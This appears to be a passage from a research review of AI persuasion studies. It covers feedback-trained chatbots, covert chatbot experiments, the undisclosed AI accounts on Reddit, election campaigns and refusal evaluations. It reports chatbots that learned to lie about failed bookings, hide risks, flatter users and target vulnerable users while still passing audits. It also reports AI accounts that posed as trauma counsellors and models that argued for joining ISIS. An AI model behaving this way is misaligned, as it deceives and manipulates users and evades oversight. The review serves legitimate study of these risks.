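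Simulated listeners can also change how the persuader behaves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports how often models used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in conversations about public policy. With real participants, 30.3% of replies contained such cues when the model was explicitly told to use them, and 8.8% did without that instruction. Both rates were higher with simulated participants, probably because they behaved differently from real ones.

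Better simulations may narrow these gaps. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener and reports experiments on 171 people. The software splits each message into points, updates the listener's beliefs, and writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. Such a listener could give a persuader more realistic practice, but only a test on people can show whether it helps.

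The reward model in *Levers* passed that test, at least with the open models. *Levers* trained it on real people's changes of opinion and measured its benefit on new participants.

### Learning influence from users' approval

Barnes had warned that companies could train persuasive systems by accident. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated one way this could happen. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, much as real users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained chatbot, and repeated the process.

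They tested four kinds of conversation. In each, the chatbot learned a different way to get approval:

- **Therapy.** Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, liked being encouraged. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking system failed, and users gave bad ratings when they heard about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk people out of the trip.
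- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did had a good experience. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

In the political result, the chatbot flattered people rather than persuading them towards a chosen view, although this may make them more certain of what they already think. The booking and advice results are closer to persuasion, because the chatbot learned to change what people do without being told to influence them.

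In a version of the therapy test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the description of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while treating the other 98% properly. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The trained model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

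Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training, which did little to reduce the harm even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking test, however, the chatbot then stopped lying about the booking and more often steered people away from making one, which is harder to detect.

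Because the users were simulated, these results may be more dramatic than they would be with real people. The researchers concede that it is unrealistic for everyone who tries something harmful to have a good experience. This objection applies less to the 2% result, which requires only a few users who reward bad advice. The researchers also cite a lower-stakes study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated them.

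Data from real users suggests that the incentive exists. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, it might confirm that a user is being persecuted, or write all of a user's romantic messages. The most common severe type, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

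In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore reward such conversations. However, people who submit ratings may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues could rarely see whether anyone's beliefs had changed. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion.

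Some developers have noticed the problem in their own products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how a team improved a chatbot already in public use. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but decided that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictions favoured flattery. They also favoured long answers over useful questions. The team instead used the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This is safer, but it still favours flattery and long answers, though less strongly.

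Training a model to persuade on harmless subjects can have side effects. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on 1,014 arguments from the Anthropic experiment, after removing the deceptive ones. They then had it discuss various claims with simulated users who disagreed, without asking it to persuade anyone. The table shows how often its first reply tried to persuade the user of the claim.

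| Type of claim | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial political views | 78% | 77% |

The largest increase was for conspiracy theories, which the training data did not promote. The model had probably learned to take a side and argue for it whatever the subject. The smaller changes could be due to chance, since these figures come from one training run. Chang and colleagues measured only whether the model tried to persuade, so it may not have become more convincing.

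### Why nobody has trained on lasting changes of opinion

No public study appears to have used reinforcement learning with real people's changes of opinion as the reward, measured either immediately or weeks later. The follow-up in *Levers* covered only the first experiment, which took place before the team trained its persuaders, so it can't show whether the extra 2.32 points from the reward model lasted.

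A model rewarded for immediate changes in people's opinions might learn tricks that wear off within days. Rewarding lasting changes would avoid this, but it is much harder. Most of the effect has faded by the time it can be measured, and opinions also change for other reasons in the meantime, which adds noise.

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of telling which of two chatbot versions is more persuasive. In this invented example, their effects on opinion differ by 1 point straight after the conversation, and 40% of that difference remains after a month, similar to the share of the effect that lasted in *Levers*. The standard deviation of opinions is 25 points.

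| | Straight after | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the versions | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| Correlation with the opinion beforehand | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| People needed per version | about 1,900 | about 22,000 |

At Barnes's rate, the conversations for both versions would cost about $12,000 for the immediate test and $147,000 for the delayed one, not counting payments for the second survey or the cost of replacing people who drop out. Reinforcement learning doesn't compare versions one pair at a time, but it has to detect equally small differences in equally noisy data.

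It also needs fresh conversations after each change to the model, so if each round takes a month, a team gets only 12 rounds a year. Training over longer periods is also technically difficult. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimise over up to ten steps of a simulated conversation, the training became unstable and did not produce much more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps.

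Researchers could save time by waiting only once. They would train a reward model on opinions measured a month after a large set of conversations, then use it to choose among drafts, as in *Levers*. Its predictions would probably be less accurate than those of a model trained on immediate opinions, and the best-of-twelve calculation shows how much a weak predictor limits the gain.

Barnes expected data on people's opinions to become easier to collect once people talked to AI personas regularly. A company with regular users could randomly give them different versions of a chatbot and compare what those users say weeks later, without paying for surveys.

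## Persuasion outside survey experiments, 2025 to 2026

Almost all the results so far come from studies that paid people to read a message or hold a conversation. Outside such studies, people can ignore a message or close the window. Two experiments measured persuasion under more ordinary conditions, one on a Reddit forum in 2024 and 2025 and one that followed people through eight weeks of chatbot use.

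### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, where people who have posted an opinion give an award called a delta to replies that make them reconsider it. According to the team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The software randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

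- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalised.** Another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models that wrote the reply received these guesses.
- **Fine-tuned.** The reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on earlier comments that won deltas.

For each post, the software wrote 16 draft replies, and a language model chose a winner by comparing them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and the account typically posted the winner after about 15 minutes.

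The team dropped posts that their authors later deleted, leaving 478. The table shows how often replies won a delta and how each kind of reply ranks against individual users with at least 30 comments in the previous year, and against "experts", who had also won at least 30 deltas.

| Replies | Won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
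| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Fine-tuned | 9% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% | | |

Personal data made no detectable difference, as in most of the larger survey experiments. The researchers wrote that the personalised replies came close to thresholds that experts link to existential risks from AI. The small number of deltas awarded is weak evidence for that claim. If the three groups were about equal in size, the personalised replies won roughly 29 deltas, the generic ones 27 and the fine-tuned ones 14.

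The abstract doesn't explain why the fine-tuned replies did worst. The model was trained on comments by people, so it may have learned their limits as well as their style. The groups also differed in which models they used. The other two drew on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the fine-tuned group used GPT-4o alone. Its 16 drafts were probably more alike, which would leave less to gain from picking the best one. This would matter only if the judging model could recognise a persuasive reply, and Chen, Chen and Li found that models are poor at this with replies from the same forum. The Reddit result is not isolated, since *Levers* also found that fine-tuning on successful conversations added almost nothing.

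### Consent, and the end of the dispute

The researchers did not ask the forum's users for consent and planned to tell them only afterwards. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the full study.

Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments, and other researchers analysed them in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). Some accounts had claimed professional expertise, described personal trauma, or claimed to belong to a racial, religious or political group. Users objected to these invented identities, the hidden automation and the profiling of posters. According to the paper's abstract, the backlash halted the experiment, but according to its introduction, the experiment finished before anyone objected. The introduction is more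 likely to be correct, because the reported data end in March.

The false identities also limit what the results show about openly identified chatbots, which can't claim to have worked as a trauma counsellor. If such claims helped win deltas, some of the accounts' success came from lying about who was speaking. The team couldn't measure how much, because every group of replies could use false identities.

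### What a delta measures

A delta does not show how far someone's opinion moved. In an example that the researchers reproduce, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects gave a delta to a reply for raising factors the poster had ignored, but may still have favoured the policy. Giving a delta is also a public courtesy on a forum that exists to reward good replies, and people who post there have already said they are willing to reconsider. The researchers did not ask posters a month later whether their opinions were still changed.

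The comparison with people also has problems, because human commenters choose which posts to answer and many write only a quick line, whereas the accounts posted the best of 16 drafts. The ranking against experts partly addresses this. The software also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, on which the models would have been out of date.

The analysis excluded more than half of the posts because their authors had deleted them. If people who were unmoved by the replies deleted their posts more often, the remaining posts would exaggerate the success rate. Random assignment makes the comparison between the three kinds of reply more reliable than the comparison with people. The experiment is fair evidence that AI replies can do well on a forum without being recognised, since no user voiced a suspicion during those months that AI had written them, but it is weak evidence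 of lasting changes of opinion.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured attitudes directly. In this preregistered experiment, 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. Kalla randomly assigned them to three groups:

- **Covert persuasion.** A custom-built chatbot argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
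- **No persuasion.** People used an unmodified chatbot.
- **Open persuasion.** People used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the covert chatbot produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21.

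The open conversation's effect is 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, given a standard deviation of 25 points. This is close to the 9.4-point average in *Levers*, so the participants were no harder to persuade than those in survey experiments. The covert effect is less than one point.

The true effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size and people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.034 would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. Even the upper end is only a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

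What the covert result means depends on how often people discussed the policy. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may not mention economic policy in eight weeks. If only one person in ten raised it, an effect of 0.34 on those people would produce the same average of 0.034, and covert arguments would be nearly as strong as open ones when people encountered them. If everyone raised the policy every week, the same average would mean that covert arguments hardly work. If people rarely raise the policy, an operator could have the chatbot bring it up, but users might notice.

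Timing could also explain part of the tenfold gap, though probably not most of it. An attitude question asked right after an open conversation measures the effect at its peak, while the effects of arguments from the second week have had more than a month to fade. In *Levers*, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

Daniel Karell has suggested, according to AlphaGalileo, that the small effects of accidental slant could add up. The experiment found little sign of this over eight weeks of deliberate argument about one policy. It did not test a chatbot that slants its answers on every subject, which would have many more chances to influence people.

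Covert influence may also work better when people have no settled view. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose an e-book from a real catalogue. When a chatbot tried to sell them particular titles, 61.2% picked one, well above the rate when the titles were only displayed prominently. Active selling still worked better than prominent placement when the chatbot labelled the books as sponsored and participants received a warning. But choosing a sponsored book matters little to a reader and doesn't require giving up an opinion.

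### How many people would have to choose the conversation

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. How much they overstate it depends on how many people would choose one. If a share *p* of users did, and nobody else moved, the average effect would be *p* × 0.36. Open persuasion would match the covert average when

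*p* = 0.034 / 0.36 = 0.094

or about 9% of users. The question with two answers gives a lower figure of about 5%, but that calculation starts from a rounded 1 point, so anything from 2% to 7% is possible.

Neither figure accounts for self-selection or for effects fading over time. If 40% of the open effect remained after a month while continued use kept the covert effect constant, the break-even share would rise to about 24%. Self-selection could raise or lower the share, because people who agree to have a political argument may be unusually curious, or they may enjoy defending what they already think.

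Real campaigns have fallen far short of 9%. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the political consultancy Vector Political sent over 3 million AI-written texts in the 2026 campaign and got over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2% of texts. At a rate of 1%, open persuasion would move the average person contacted by 0.0036 standard deviations, about a tenth of the covert effect.

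This complicates Kalla's conclusion. Open persuasion has a much larger effect on each person it reaches, but covert persuasion reaches everyone who already uses the chatbot and brings up the subject. Companies that run popular chatbots have such an audience and campaigns don't, so the covert result matters more for judging what those companies could do than what campaigns could do.

### The cost of an audience

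*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it costs to get people's attention. It uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because everyone in the treatment group receives the message.

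Their first experiment compared chatbots based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher, both in favour of lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants. The two were about equally persuasive. On a five-point scale, the chatbots moved people 0.36 points at first and 0.21 points after five weeks, and the video moved them 0.35 and 0.20 points. Chatbots that claimed to be human did no better than those that said they were AI. A second experiment, with a newer model and short campaign adverts on three issues, again found no advantage for the chatbots.

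To estimate costs, the team started from an effect of about 5 percentage points on support a month later for both the video and the chatbot. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's survey effect would remain in the real world, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The team used 1%, which reduces the video's effect to 0.05 points. They assumed that the chatbot's effect would not shrink at all.

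| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's lower cost depends entirely on this unequal treatment. With the experts' median of 14%, the YouTube advert would cost about $7 per person persuaded, which is less than the chatbot would cost even if it kept its full effect. If both methods lost the same share of their effect, adverts would be roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper, because reaching someone with an advert costs that much less.

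It is reasonable to assume that chatbots keep more of their survey effect than adverts do, since people who choose to talk to a chatbot are at least paying attention. But even if adverts kept only 1% of theirs, a chatbot that recruits users through Meta would have to keep between half and three quarters of its own to outperform them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Meta users engaged less with the chatbot than paid participants did. Newer models are more persuasive, but in Chen, Kalla and Le's August 2025 comparison they were about twice as persuasive as adverts, which is far from enough to close the gap.

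Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert with the $1 payment (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The "votes" in this calculation are people who came to support a policy on tuition fees, many of whom would not change their vote over it.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes the same point about attention in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the easy part. The harder parts, he argues, are getting someone's attention and then shifting a view they already hold. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses, such as chatbots that help people quit smoking, as well as bad ones. AI Snake Oil's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* had made a similar case about the 2024 elections, arguing that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but no cheaper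 to distribute. In half of the 78 cases it examined, nobody had intended to deceive.

### The 2026 midterm elections

By November 2026, campaigns had used AI in a national American election. Karthik Tadepalli looked for the effects in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) and found none. Tadepalli argues that if AI can out-argue champion debaters, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, some result should be visible by now.

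Much of the case rests on political advertising. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it supporting Republicans, many of whom lost. The polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the adverts had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

This is weak evidence about persuasion by language models. The best-known adverts used AI to make pictures and video rather than arguments. One showed Democratic politicians hiding in a Trojan horse. The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle suggested in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that such adverts failed partly because they were absurd. Poll errors are also a poor measure of the adverts' effect, because a four-point error can easily hide a one-point gain from AI, and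 any voters whom the adverts won over before the last polls would already have appeared in them.

The evidence on text-message campaigns is more relevant because they used language models to hold conversations. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. Conversations in *Levers* averaged nine minutes, so the low reply rate is a bigger obstacle than keeping people engaged once they reply.

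If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations made someone 5 percentage points more likely to support a position a month later, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, they persuaded about 1,750 people across all the firm's races. That estimate is probably too high, since many of the conversations must have been short. No controlled study has measured their effect on opinions.

The campaigns may not have used the most persuasive approach either. Marty Santalucia of Vector told CBS News that the firm had trained its AI in deep canvassing, which in *Levers* did worse than a basic request to persuade. But campaigns also use the conversations to learn what voters care about, and a later survey of attitudes would not measure that benefit.

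Tadepalli's explanation for the gap is that experiments make persuasion easier. Participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their views strongly, and the AI can write long paragraphs to someone who treats it as a trustworthy source. Kalla's results, which came out nine days after Tadepalli's essay, support the point about attention. They don't support the idea that AI loses its persuasive power outside surveys, since an open conversation would have had an effect of 0.36 on the same people who hardly moved under covert persuasion.

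### Foreign influence operations

State-backed operators have also adopted language models. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who used it to produce articles in bulk. The effect of these uses on public opinion is still unknown.

Influence operations have usually reached few people. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the use of its models for this purpose scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. Before the 2026 midterms, the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles (CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did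 not seem to sway the US midterm elections*).

Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and pays influencers to spread them, did better by a different measure. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University followed 11 of its false stories about purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his family. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), they explain that they could track a story claiming his wife had spent a million dollars at Cartier by counting posts that contained both "Zelenskyy" and "Cartier", because hardly anyone had mentioned the two together before. On average, a story made up about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

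The count includes people who mocked or corrected the stories, and it does not show that anyone believed them. Linvill argues that belief was not the aim. Politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they think, and act on it. The study did not test whether AI contributed to the campaign's reach. It does show that an operation can have effects that attitude scales don't measure, so a lack of evidence for attitude change does not establish that an operation had no effect.

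### How much a small effect could matter

Another reply to Tadepalli is that campaigns have had only one election to learn from. CNA reports that spending on AI-generated adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026. A further reply is that some interference may come to light much later or never, partly because its targets have reasons to keep quiet, as Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence of a hidden effect.

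A small effect can still decide a close contest. David Rand told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 Americans in the 2024 election experiment switched their stated vote (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). He also warned that stated intentions are not votes. In a hypothetical race with 500,000 voters, a campaign texts all of them and 1.2%, or 6,000 people, hold a conversation. At the rate Rand gave, 240 of them would switch, changing the gap between the candidates by 480 votes, or about a tenth of a percentage point. If a third of the effect lasted until election day, the gap would change by 160 votes.

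A chatbot that covertly favours one side could have a larger effect in the same race. Suppose that half the voters use it regularly, half of those oppose the position it favours, and it persuades 1% of these opponents, as on Kalla's two-answer question. It would then convert 1,250 voters, even though none of them had agreed to a political conversation. But the true effect may be zero rather than 1%, and a policy opinion is easier to change than a vote.

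Researchers at Princeton University had users in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT about the midterms through their own accounts. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that, when asked for voting advice, ChatGPT said which candidate was better in 2 of 576 answers before the election and in 34 of 616 about a week after it. Most of the later suggestions favoured Democrats. Before the election, 78% of answers to such requests cited an official source of voting information, and afterwards none did. The timing suggests that OpenAI had put special limits in place for the election, which it could also remove.

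### When models refuse to persuade

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure how often models refuse when prompted to persuade. It covers 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories. The researchers told ten models to persuade a simulated user of each claim, and another model judged whether the replies were attempts to persuade.

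All ten models complied with every request to persuade a user of a harmless fact or opinion. On controversial political subjects and on weakening human control of AI, only the Claude models refused. Claude and a small Llama model also refused on some conspiracy theories. Every model sometimes refused on plainly harmful topics, such as violence and human trafficking, but most still often tried to persuade. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, argued that a user should join the terrorist group ISIS. Techniques for getting around a model's safeguards made persuasion attempts more common.

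The test measures attempts to persuade, not success, and its models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Some later models refuse more often. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Several models could both raise and lower belief, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

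Telling a model to use only accurate information is another safeguard, and it doesn't require refusal. When Costello and colleagues did this, the model became dramatically less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, because few true facts support a false theory. The same instruction would restrain a model much less in ordinary political disputes, where both sides can cite accurate evidence. Refusals also don't cover most political topics, and someone with an open model can train them away, as researchers did in 2026 using conspiracy websites.

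### Company frameworks and the law

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main risks in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for before a release. In 2024 it rated its o1 model "medium risk" for persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that this rating relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were, which is a poor guide to whether messages change minds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

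Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold concerns models that people could misuse to cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, which is far more than shifting survey answers by a few points.

American law does little to limit campaign chatbots. Most states do not require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI, according to CBS News, and the roughly 30 state laws that KPBS counts concern deepfakes in adverts. Requiring disclosure might have some effect, depending on what campaigns had to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a chatbot's effect by showing people its instructions, though they had picked issues on which chatbots were especially persuasive. Telling people only that the chatbot was an AI made no difference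 in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy with accurate facts would probably be legal. Kalla's chatbot hid its purpose, so it comes closer to what the law describes, but a regulator would struggle to prove significant harm from an average shift of one percentage point.
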